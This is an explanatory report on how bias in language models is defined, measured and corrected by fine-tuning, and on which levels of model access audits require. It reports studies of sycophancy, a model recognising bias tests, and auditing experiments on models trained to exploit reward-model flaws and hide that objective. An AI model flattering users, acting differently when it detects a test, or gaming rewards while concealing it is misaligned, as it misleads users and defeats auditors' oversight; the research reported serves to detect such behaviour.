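# Reducing bias in language models by fine-tuning, and the access to the model it requires

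## Bias, fine-tuning and levels of access to a model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. People use such models to screen job applications, forecast share prices and answer questions, and the answers often lean consistently in one direction. Bias is a systematic gap between a model's answers and a stated standard. Random error scatters answers on both sides of the standard, so averaging over many questions reduces it, but averaging does not remove bias. The standard of correction is the behaviour that people measure the model against and may later train it towards. Someone has to choose that standard, and people who choose different ones can disagree about whether a model is biased even when they agree on every measurement.

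A simple standard for hiring is that two candidates who differ only in name should get the same answer. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of such candidates, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name, and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 (2023) answered yes to the White names 2.12 percentage points more often. The models from 2024 and later showed either no clear gap or a gap in favour of Black names, which reached 3.01 points in one small Llama model. Gaps in either direction are biases by this standard, and because the direction differs between models, it should not be assumed beforehand.

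What differs between the two candidates also matters. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs. The two versions of each CV had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in wording ("decisive" for men, "empathetic" for women). On average, every model estimated salaries 1 to 3 per cent higher for the male versions, and the wording explains a good part of that gap.

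The standard for judging bias in forecasts can sometimes be calculated. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B series of numbers that followed a known rule, so that they could work out the best possible forecast. The model's forecasts followed recent movements too closely. In series where each number was independent of the last, each point by which the model raised a forecast was associated with an outcome about 0.46 points below the raised forecast. Real share prices have no such known rule, so for those the economists used the actual subsequent returns as the standard.

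A third kind of bias is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. One way to measure it is to ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a line such as "I think the answer is B" before the question the second time. The bias is any shift towards B from the first answer. Sycophancy is nearly universal in current products. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models from 17 companies, and every model gave users more considerations for their initial leaning than against it. Newer models were no better or worse than older ones.

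### How a model is built, and where bias gets in

A model consists of a fairly simple program and a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns input into output. Qwen3-32B has 32 billion weights. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each input, it computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then a probability for every token that might come next, without changing the weights. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

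Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text from websites, books and papers. The result, a base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on prompts paired with the answers it should give (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and after that on preferences, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. Some do this last step with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would choose. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs directly.

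Pretraining text reflects the habits of the people who wrote it. In their forecasting paper, Gao and colleagues point to financial journalism, analyst commentary and investment forums, where writers constantly extrapolate from recent performance. This habit is a plausible origin of the forecasting bias, though Gao and colleagues did not test that explanation.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested models for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question influences the answer. They fine-tuned two base models, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Fine-tuning still changed individual biases a lot. With each model's own data, it raised one bias to 0.50 in the first model and lowered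 it to −0.32 in the second, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Preference data can itself add bias, since people may like being agreed with. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in three public datasets the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, that ties were common, and that the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

A small bias can grow, however. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines superficial features that are unevenly distributed between chosen and rejected answers, and finds that reward models often rely on them more than people do. Optimisation then favours whatever the reward model overvalues. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the simplest case, which is drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. A larger N selects answers from further into the high end of the reward scale.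 If agreement earns a slight bonus there, the selected answers will be disproportionately agreeable.

Reward models also inherit biases from their own pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models trained on the same preferences but built on different base models, and finds that they differed in how they valued words about personal agency and communion with others. More preference data narrowed the difference between the Llama and Gemma versions, but after 100,000 preferences both still differed from a version built on Qwen.

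*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that models were already sycophantic before preference training, the stage usually blamed for it. The paper compared three model families whose developers had published a copy of the model after every stage. Across three benchmarks, the models were at least 92 per cent as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. In the SmolLM3 family, agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 71.4 per cent in the base model to 91.8 per cent after SFT and then stayed at about that level. OLMo 3 was an exception, because its largest rise on that benchmark, from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent, came after preference training, in a final round of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

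Part of the confusion is that "sycophancy" covers more than one behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that every base model they tested already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when it was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. Dropping an answer merely because the user objected was largely absent from the base models but present in all the later versions. Yang and colleagues, however, found that base models abandoned correct answers under pushback more often than fine-tuned ones did. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the rebuttals they used. Yang and colleagues escalated theirs to arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues used only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right".

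Other biases seem to arise after pretraining. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven base models and their chat versions which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. The base version of Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, while its chat version favoured China at odds of roughly 18 to 1. Six of the seven model families shifted in the direction expected from the developer's home country. The sample is small, and a forced choice may not reveal a base model's preferences, but the difference between the two Qwen versions is too large to dismiss.

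The origin of a bias therefore has to be established case by case. It often matters less to someone correcting a finished model, because they can seldom redo pretraining and can usually only add another training stage at the end.

### What fine-tuning changes and a prompt does not

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. It compares the model's output on an example with the desired output, shifts the weights slightly to make the desired output more probable, and repeats this over thousands of examples. It can adjust all the weights or, as in the widely used method LoRA, leave the original weights frozen and train a small set of added ones. Either way, the model then behaves differently on every relevant input without special instructions. Because the model uses the same weights for all tasks, its behavior may also change on inputs that the fine-tuning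 was not meant to affect.

A prompt changes a model's input but not its weights. An instruction such as "ignore the applicant's name" alters the activations for that conversation and may change the answer, but it has to be given again in the next conversation. Since an answer depends on both the weights and the prompt, a different prompt can change the same model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues' conclusion that rewording the input cannot correct a bias encoded in the weights is therefore too strong as a general rule. Experiments are needed to determine how much a prompt reduces a given bias.

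### Five levels of access

Whether someone can fine-tune a model depends on what its owner allows. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The company that owns a closed model keeps the weights and sells use of the model. There are several levels of access between typing into a chat window and having the weights.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access with terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and analysing outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access, including to the weights and to fine-tuning. The paper adds "de facto white-box" access, which lets someone run any procedure on the model but not copy its weights. The last column of the table matches these terms to the five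 levels.

| Level | What a person can see | What a person can change | Who typically has it | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Answers | The prompt | Anyone with an account | Black-box |
| Text with token probabilities | Answers and the probabilities of the likeliest tokens | The prompt | Developers using certain programming interfaces | Grey-box |
| Hosted fine-tuning of a closed model | Answers of the tuned model | The prompt and the training examples; the weights only indirectly | Customers of the few companies that offer it | No exact match |
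| Hosted training of an open-weight model | Answers and the trained weights | Training data, training objective and training loop | Customers of training services | Close to white-box |
| Full weight access | Weights, activations and all token probabilities | Anything | The model's developer; for open-weight models, anyone with suitable hardware | White-box |

Token probabilities are more useful than their place in the table suggests. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.70, which falls to 0.45 when the user suggests a wrong one. The correct option may still be the most likely, so the model's answer stays the same even though the suggestion clearly had an effect. Someone with text-only access can estimate these probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this is much more expensive.

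Only some services offer this level of access. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 710 working connections to models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. Of these, 164 (23 per cent) returned token probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens at a time. This access is also disappearing from the most advanced models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can request the probabilities only with the model's reasoning switched off, so they cannot get them from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which do not allow reasoning to be switched off.

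The older terms for levels of access describe hosted fine-tuning poorly. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning among the techniques that grey-box access rules out, yet a customer who sees neither weights nor activations can order it as a service. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes one form, in which the customer uploads prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer, and Google trains the closed Gemini model to make the preferred kind more likely. The customer chooses the examples but has little control over anything else. A provider can also withdraw the service. OpenAI is withdrawing its own and will accept no new training jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027.

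Training services for open-weight models give customers much more access. On Tinker, customers write the training loop and the loss function, the formula that scores how far an output is from the desired one, and the company that runs it, Thinking Machines, supplies the hardware. Tinker trains only by LoRA, but customers can download the resulting weights, which gives them the level of access in the last row of the table.

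Only large laboratories have full access to the weights of the strongest closed models. Working with the weights of smaller open models takes very little hardware. Bladon and Bent ran all fourteen of their models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, on a single consumer graphics card.

Access to a model at any of these levels is separate from knowing how it was made. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. Someone can have all of a model's weights without any of this. Meta, for example, publishes the weights of Llama 3.1 but not the text it was pretrained on. Yang and colleagues could make their stage-by-stage comparison only because other developers had released their training data and intermediate versions as well as the weights.

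An outside examiner can also receive documents but no weights. Researchers disagree about how much access an examiner needs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the necessary minimum, while Casper and colleagues think it too little for a rigorous audit. The question now has practical importance for regulators because the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026.

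## Defining and measuring the bias before changing the model

Correcting a bias requires a standard to train towards and a measurement precise enough to detect a change. Neither needs access to the weights, but both limit what training can achieve later. A model cannot learn from a standard that nobody can turn into examples, and a test too small to detect the original bias cannot show that training removed it.

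### Choosing the standard

Some questions have a right answer that can be checked by calculation or against a document. Examples are the artificial number series that Gao and colleagues used for forecasting, and simple reading questions. If a text states that the porter lost the file and the model answers that the nurse did, the model is wrong under any view of fairness.

In hiring, the right decision is seldom known, because nobody learns how the rejected candidates would have performed. An examiner can still test for bias with matched pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the attribute under test. The model should give both inputs the same answer, and the examiner does not need to know which answer is right. Because the test does not check whether answers are right, a model that rejects every applicant passes it, so the quality of the decisions needs a separate check.

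The examiner also has to decide which features count as part of an attribute such as gender. Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested how four models wrote three types of workplace document. Requests with features more common in women's writing, such as hedges and tag questions ("isn't it?"), got shorter, less sophisticated and less formal answers. The effect remained after Field controlled for the complexity of the request and for features that carried over into the answer. A male or female name at the end of the request had no effect, so an audit that swapped only names would have found no bias in any of the four models. Someone who writes informally may want an informal answer, so the examiner also has to decide whether the effect of wording counts as bias.

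Political balance is harder to define, because people disagree about the standard. Suppose 70 per cent of a country's voters support a new tax. A balanced model might argue for the tax 70 per cent of the time, give both sides equal space, follow the majority of economists or decline to take a position. A model that meets any one of these standards is biased by at least one of the others. Bladon and Bent found odds of 18 to 1 for China in one chat model, which is a bias relative to the baseline they chose, an even split between countries.

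Matched pairs are one way to narrow the disagreement. The examiner asks the model for a persuasive essay in favour of the tax and another against it, then compares their quality and the number of refusals. Anthropic published a test of this kind in 2025. The examiner doesn't have to decide who is right about the tax, but somebody still has to choose the pairs. Equal treatment seems reasonable for opposing views on taxation but not for opposing views on whether vaccines cause autism. Many questions fall between these two, and people dispute whether the evidence on them is settled.

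### When fairness standards conflict

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 in A and 30 in B are qualified. A selector that makes no mistakes picks 50 people from A and 30 from B. Someone whose standard is equal selection rates will call this biased and may ask for 40 from each group. The selector can only do that by rejecting 10 qualified people from A and accepting 10 unqualified people from B.

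| Selector | Picked from A | Picked from B | Qualified but rejected | Unqualified but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 50 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal selection | 40 | 40 | 10, all in A | 10, all in B |

The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, T the share of its qualified members whom the selector picks, and F the share of its unqualified members whom the selector picks. The group's selection rate is then pT + (1 − p)F. If T and F are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by (p_A − p_B)(T − F). This difference is zero only when the groups are equally qualified or when T equals F, in which case qualified people are no more likely to be picked than unqualified people. For example, with T at 0.8 and F at 0.1, the selector picks 45 people from A and 31 from B.

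This matters because some rules are based on selection rates. As a rule of thumb, US agencies have since 1978 treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The selector that makes no mistakes has a ratio of only three fifths (30 against 50). New York City's Local Law 144, one of the audit laws that Cen and Alur list, requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring tools for disparate impact before first use and every year afterwards. The law sets no pass mark, but the published figures would make the selector with no errors look worse than the one with twenty.

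A matched-pair audit, which changes only an applicant's group, would give the opposite result. It would find no bias in the faultless selector, which uses only qualifications, but it would find bias in the equal-selection version, which accepts some people from B whom it would have rejected had they belonged to A.

Which standard is better depends partly on where the 50 and the 30 came from. If they came from an exam that undercounts ability in group B, the "faultless" selector repeats the exam's error. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) adopts the working assumption that any skew between groups signals a structural bias that needs correcting, even though the occupational stereotypes it found in one Llama model mirrored US employment statistics. But a forecaster asked to guess the sex of an unknown nurse would want to use those statistics. Both positions are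 coherent, but they call for different training data, so whoever trains the model has to pick one.

### Matched-pair audits and how many pairs they need

Text-only access is enough for a matched-pair audit, because the examiner only has to send both versions and count the decisions. The method also works for speech. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that University of Washington researchers found that models from Google and OpenAI scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script. But speech is harder to match than text, because two people reading the same words may differ in pace, pitch and microphone as well as accent. A convincing test therefore needs either many speakers per accent or artificial voices.

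The usual mistake is to test too few cases. Suppose an examiner wants to detect a gap of 3 percentage points between two groups' rates of "yes". By convention, the examiner accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a gap that does not exist and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. For a normal distribution, these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the true gap has to be about their sum, 2.80 standard errors.

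With two separate groups of n applicants and a yes rate near 50 per cent, each answer has a variance of 0.25, and the difference between the two rates has a variance of 0.5/n. Setting 0.03 equal to 2.80 × √(0.5/n) gives

n = 2.80² × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 4,360 applicants per group.

Matched pairs need far fewer, because most of the variation between applicants cancels. Each pair scores +1 if only the first version gets a yes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both get the same answer. If 10 per cent of pairs get different decisions, the variance per pair is about 0.10, and

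n = 2.80² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870 pairs.

A 3-point gap then means that 6.5 per cent of pairs favour one group and 3.5 per cent favour the other. The examiner needs about 1,740 answers instead of 8,720.

That saving depends on the model giving stable answers. Most services pick tokens with some randomness, so the same CV can get a yes on one request and a no on the next. In the extreme case, where the model answers yes or no at random with equal probability, half of all pairs disagree by chance, and the formula gives 4,360 pairs again. An examiner can measure this noise by sending the same CVs twice, and reduce it by switching off the randomness, where the service allows it, or by averaging several answers to each question.

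Smaller gaps take many more pairs to detect, since halving the gap quadruples the number required. At the same 10 per cent disagreement, a 1-point gap needs about 7,800 pairs. The 24,024 pairs per model in the hiring study by Gao and colleagues would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.6 points if the pairs were independent, but pairs often are not. For example, thirty CVs with 29 pairs of names each also make 870 pairs, but a quirk in one CV then affects all 29 of its pairs.

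Showing that training reduced a gap takes more pairs than detecting the gap. If training halves a 3-point gap, the change to detect is 1.5 points, which takes four times as many pairs. If the measurements before and after training had independent errors, the number would double, to about 7,000. Using the same pairs both times cancels some of the error, but those pairs then have to stay out of the training data.

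A result that misses statistical significance does not show that a model is fair. A test with 100 pairs would miss a real 3-point gap about 84 per cent of the time. Evaluators should report the measured gap with its margin of error, which here would be about 6 points either way.

### Ready-made questions

Building thousands of good pairs takes work, so developers often use published question sets. Parrish and colleagues (2022) built one of the most common, BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), which has more than 58,000 multiple-choice questions. A typical question mentions an older and a younger person and asks which is bad with technology. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't indicate who it is, so the right answer is that there is not enough information. A second version adds a sentence that gives the answer, which sometimes fits the stereotype and sometimes contradicts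 it.

BBQ yields an accuracy and a bias score. If a share b of the answers that name a person follow the stereotype, the bias score is 2b − 1, which runs from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always with it). For ambiguous questions, this value is multiplied by the model's error rate. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 ambiguous questions correctly and follows the stereotype in 80 of its 100 errors therefore scores (2 × 0.8 − 1) × 0.1, or 0.06.

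Multiplying by the error rate makes sense as a measure of harm, because rare errors do less damage, but it also makes strong models hard to tell apart. At 99 per cent accuracy the score cannot exceed 0.01, even if every error follows the stereotype. A near-zero score on the ambiguous questions may therefore show only that the model has learned to answer "not enough information" in this format, an option that is missing when it estimates a salary or writes a reference letter. The questions have also been public since 2022, so they may be in the training data of later models.

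Zhao and colleagues' 2018 test, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a gendered pronoun. The model has to decide which person the pronoun refers to. In half of the sentences, grammar allows only one answer, as in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient". In the other half, the pronoun could grammatically refer to either person. An unbiased model should do equally well whether the answer fits the stereotype or contradicts it.

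Sivakumar and colleagues used WinoBias to compare two levels of access to the same models. They first compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two occupations, then asked for written answers to multiple-choice questions. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They then averaged the absolute values of these differences, so that a male lean for "mechanic" could not cancel a female lean for "nurse".

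Measured by token probabilities, Llama 3 8B got 94 per cent of the unambiguous sentences right when they fitted the stereotype and 67 per cent when they did not. When the model instead wrote its answers, after a few solved examples in the prompt, the figures rose to 99.6 and 94 per cent, which closed most of the gap. On the ambiguous sentences, however, the average difference between "he" and "she" was almost the same, at 46.0 points by probabilities and 45.9 in writing. The model had become more accurate when the sentence contained the answer, but it still relied on the stereotype as much as before when the sentence did not.

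Among larger models, going from probabilities to written answers without examples cut the difference on ambiguous sentences from 38 to 17 points for Llama 3 70B but raised it from 40 to 45 for Falcon 40B. The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Across occupations, the two kinds of measurement correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. On a shortened version of BBQ, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

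Someone who can see only a model's text output can learn the direction of its bias on gender and occupation about as well as someone who can see its probabilities. But the measured size of the bias depends on how the questions are asked. A team that measures the bias in one format before training and in another afterward could easily mistake the effect of the format change for an effect of training.

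### Scoring sentences with token probabilities

Some tests compare the probabilities a language model assigns to two sentences, without having it generate an answer. The model assigns a probability to any text, calculated as the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it.

CrowS-Pairs (Nangia et al., 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention. In each pair, one sentence is more stereotyped, such as "The old man could not use the phone" compared with "The young man could not use the phone". Comparing the probabilities of the whole sentences would be misleading, because "old" and "young" differ in frequency for reasons unrelated to phones. Nangia and colleagues therefore scored only the probability of the words the two sentences share, given the word that differs. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped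 sentence scores higher, and the ideal is 50.

This measure was designed for an older type of model, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. Current models predict each word only from the words before it, so the words before "old" or "young" have the same probability in both sentences, and only the words after it can reveal bias.

StereoSet, by Nadeem and colleagues, tests language ability as well as bias. Each item offers a stereotyped continuation, an anti-stereotyped one and a meaningless one. The language score L is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to the meaningless one, and the stereotype score S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotyped continuation to the anti-stereotyped one. The combined score is L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50. A model with L at 90 and S at 60 gets 72, and one that always prefers the stereotype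 gets 0. A model that chooses at random has the ideal S of 50, but its L is also 50, so its combined score is only 50.

Both tests have serious weaknesses. Blodgett and colleagues (2021) found many items that expressed no clear stereotype, or in which the two sentences differed in more than the group mentioned. The ideal of 50 per cent is also a choice, and an odd one for statements that are more often true of one group than of another.

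Bias tests that score fixed sentences require the probability of every word in each sentence, including unlikely words. A service that returns only the most likely tokens may omit the unlikely ones, so in practice these tests work only on open-weight models. With a closed model, the examiner can often turn the comparison into a question with options A and B and read the probabilities of the two letters.

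Probabilities are most useful when the bias concerns something that nobody asks the model about. In one such study, described in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then measured how strongly ten open-weight models associated the writer, as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, with words such as "reliable" or "shady". Across more than half a million scores, the models associated the dialects with different stereotypes.

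Earlier work had compared only Standard American English with African American English, so nobody could tell whether models were reacting to race or to the prestige of the dialect. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin help separate these explanations because they differ in prestige but come from the same country.

An examiner who sees only a model's text can find some effects of covert dialect bias by varying the dialect, although this takes more questions than it would with access to the probabilities. For example, language models' answers have suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English than for speakers of Standard American English. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah argued that this bias is in the probabilities and not in the final text, so ordinary testing of outputs will not catch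 it. This is true when testers ask a model for its opinion of a group, since the dialect study never mentions race, but it is too strong as a claim about all text-only testing.

### Measuring models that reason before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning can also be measured for bias. The Implicit Association Test, used in psychology, measures how quickly people sort words under different rules. People are usually faster when the rule fits a familiar association, such as men with careers, than when the rule reverses that association. Lee and Lai (2025) replaced reaction time with the number of tokens a model uses for reasoning in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, a preprint of a study that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026.

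Researchers gave five models ten tests of association, with 20 wordings of each question. In one test, the model had to sort the name Steve using either the rule "men belong to career, women to family" or its reverse. OpenAI's o3-mini used on average 53 per cent more reasoning tokens when the rule went against the usual association, and the difference was significant in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed a weaker form of the same pattern in eight tests. The two smaller open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B, mostly showed it too.

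Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on race and gender, using more tokens when the rule fitted the stereotype. It also often recognised the test. The abbreviation "IAT" appeared 1,672 times in its reasoning and only 7 times in DeepSeek-R1's. Lee and Lai suspect safety training, but recognising the test did not by itself explain the token counts. Recognition still matters for any audit, because a model may behave differently when it identifies a bias test than when it sorts real applications.

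The refusals are easier to interpret than the token counts. o3-mini refused 761 times, and 85 per cent of those refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype, whereas Claude refused 2,756 times, and 84 per cent of those came when the rule matched the stereotype. Nearly all the refusals concerned race. An audit that discards refusals as missing data would miss this difference, which users would notice.

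The token counts are weaker evidence of prejudice than the test's name suggests. All five models also needed more tokens to pair insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones. The method detects departures from familiar associations, some of which are harmless, and using more tokens on an artificial sorting task does not necessarily mean making a worse decision about a person. The method's advantage is that it requires very little access to the model. OpenAI told customers how many reasoning tokens o3-mini used, though only in multiples of 64, without showing them the reasoning.

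It is unclear whether reasoning itself reduces bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions in implicit bias of up to 91 per cent in some settings, with large differences between models and topics. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found no significant reduction across ten models. The two results may be compatible, because an average over ten models can hide a large effect in a few of them. Jia, Wen and colleagues also found that stronger associations went with more discriminatory choices in simulated medical decisions.

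It is safer to test the model with the same reasoning setting it will have in use. This is a problem with closed models whose owners provide token probabilities only when reasoning is off, because the probabilities then describe a configuration that the model's users may never use.

### Looking for an attribute in the activations

With the weights, an examiner can check whether a model encodes an attribute that never appears in its answers. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes in the model's activations. The examiner runs the model on, say, 2,000 job applications by men and women, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the applicant's sex from them. In its simplest form, the probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability. If the probe predicts well on applications it wasn't trained on, the activations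 at that layer contain information about the applicant's sex.

Because a layer can contain thousands of numbers, a probe may find accidental patterns in them. The examiner therefore needs to train a second probe on shuffled labels and confirm that it fails. The examiner also needs to check whether the applications contain words that reveal the applicant's sex. If they contain the word "she", a probe will find sex in the activations of any competent model, which is not evidence of discrimination.

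Even when a probe clearly detects an attribute, it shows only that the model encodes it. Field found that the models encoded names at the end of a request in the same representational space as gendered wording, yet only the wording changed the answers. A probe for gender could therefore have flagged names that had no measurable effect on the output. To show that a model uses an attribute, the examiner has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

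Field's analysis also suggests that a simple repair is unlikely. The models encoded the wording in their early layers, entangled with other features, so removing it could damage those features.

### How much access an audit needs

This affects what an outside auditor should be allowed to see, because the objections that Casper and colleagues raise to text-only audits also apply to bias. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors mainly find the problems they thought to look for. They cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so they cannot tell whether a company has corrected a bias or only blocked the answers that reveal it. A model may also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. The most serious problem is that a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without changing how it behaves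 elsewhere.

Cen and Alur argue that testing a system's responses gives direct evidence of its behaviour, whereas a finding about its code or training data still has to be connected to what the system does. Text-only tests also do not expose trade secrets, cost less, and can stay the same when the company changes how it builds the model. Being able to reuse the same tests is a considerable advantage for a regulator who wants to repeat an audit every year. Auditors can also run them before release, on cases that have not yet arisen.

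The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur call text-only access a minimum and admit that it cannot show what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. They would add token probabilities or other information where a particular question requires it, but they reject full access to the training process as a general requirement.

One way to decide how much more evidence to ask for is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test, with the law's presumption as the starting hypothesis. With 100 matched pairs, 10 per cent of which get different decisions, an auditor will detect a 3-point gap only about 16 per cent of the time if the law presumes the model fair. If the company instead has to show that the gap is below 3 points, no model can pass with that many pairs, because the margin of error is wider than 3 points. With about 950 pairs, a model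 with no gap would pass this stricter test 80 per cent of the time. Asking more text-only questions can therefore make up for a shortage of evidence, but it does not help an auditor who has not thought of the right question.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested that situation in an auditing game at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to produce whatever reward models overrate, including responses that exploit known flaws in their judgement, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

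This supports Casper and colleagues, though less firmly than the score suggests, because there was only one text-only team and the successful teams had two advantages at once. Searching the training data helped the successful teams, but auditors of an open-weight model often lack that data.

The results of a larger successor, *AuditBench* (2026), point partly in the other direction. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not admit to, and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Tools that read the activations sometimes helped, but the agent did best with text-only tools in which other models wrote a wide variety of prompts. The human team in the 2025 game may have been limited as much by the range of questions they asked as by their lack of access. Automated questioning has become inexpensive, which strengthens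 the case for text-only audits, at least when the auditor can send as many prompts as necessary.

Both experiments concern behaviours that the auditor does not know in advance. Measuring a known bias is easier because the attribute and the standard are already defined, and 870 well-made pairs may be enough. After training, though, the person correcting the bias faces the same problem as the auditor, because they have to find out what else has changed.

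## Supervised fine-tuning towards correct answers

The most direct way to correct a bias is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the right answers, if somebody can write them down. The forecasting study by Gao and colleagues is worth examining in full because a formula supplies the right answers for half of the study, and the published tables are detailed enough to check its conclusions.

### A number series with a known rule

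Extrapolation bias is the tendency to expect recent movements to continue more than they really do. Measuring it requires a series in which someone knows how much of each movement will last. Gao and colleagues borrowed theirs from an experiment on about 207 people that Afrouzi and colleagues published in 2023. A computer generates each series by the rule

xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here xₜ is the current value, xₜ₋₁ is the value before it, and εₜ is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 20. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). The persistence, ρ, is the share of each value that carries over to the next. At ρ = 0 the series is pure noise, and at ρ = 1 every shock lasts forever.

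Nobody can predict the next shock, so the best forecasts of the next two values are ρxₜ and ρ²xₜ. If the latest value xₜ is 30 and the persistence ρ is 0.6, these forecasts are 18 and 10.8.

The human forecasters saw the last 40 values as a graph, while Qwen3-32B received them as numbers. It had to forecast the next two values in each round, as new values arrived. Gao and colleagues asked the model for the change from the latest value instead of the level, because people reading a graph seem to start from the last point. They used levels of persistence from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

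### How a regression detects overreaction

This procedure produces two forecasts of every value, one made two periods ahead and a newer one made a round later. The revision is the newer forecast minus the older one. The error is the actual value minus the newer forecast. Gao and colleagues then estimated

error = a + b × revision

If a forecaster uses new information correctly, revisions do not predict errors, and b is zero. A negative b indicates overreaction, meaning that outcomes tend to fall short of newly raised forecasts.

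Suppose the persistence is 0, so the best forecast is always 0, but a forecaster predicts half of the latest value for both coming periods. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every value is either 20 or −20, with equal probability. There are four equally likely cases.

| Previous value | Latest value | Older forecast | Newer forecast | Revision | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
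| −20 | 20 | −10 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 20 | −20 | 10 | −10 | −20 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| −20 | −20 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |

The slope b is the average of revision times error (−100) divided by the average squared revision (200), which gives −0.5. This is close to the −0.456 that Gao and colleagues measured for the original Qwen model at this persistence.

The example also shows a weakness in the measure. At persistence 0, the coefficient b shows whether a forecaster reacts to noise but barely reflects how strongly. A forecaster who predicted only a tenth of the latest value would make revisions of 4 and errors of 2, and b would still be −0.5.

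### Target answers and separate data

Gao and colleagues first recorded the original model's forecasts on a set of test prompts, then excluded those prompts from training.

For the artificial series, they used the best possible forecasts as target answers rather than the values that actually came next, because each actual value includes a shock with a standard deviation of 20, which would obscure the pattern the model was meant to learn. They generated 128 series at each level of persistence, which gave about 30,000 training examples.

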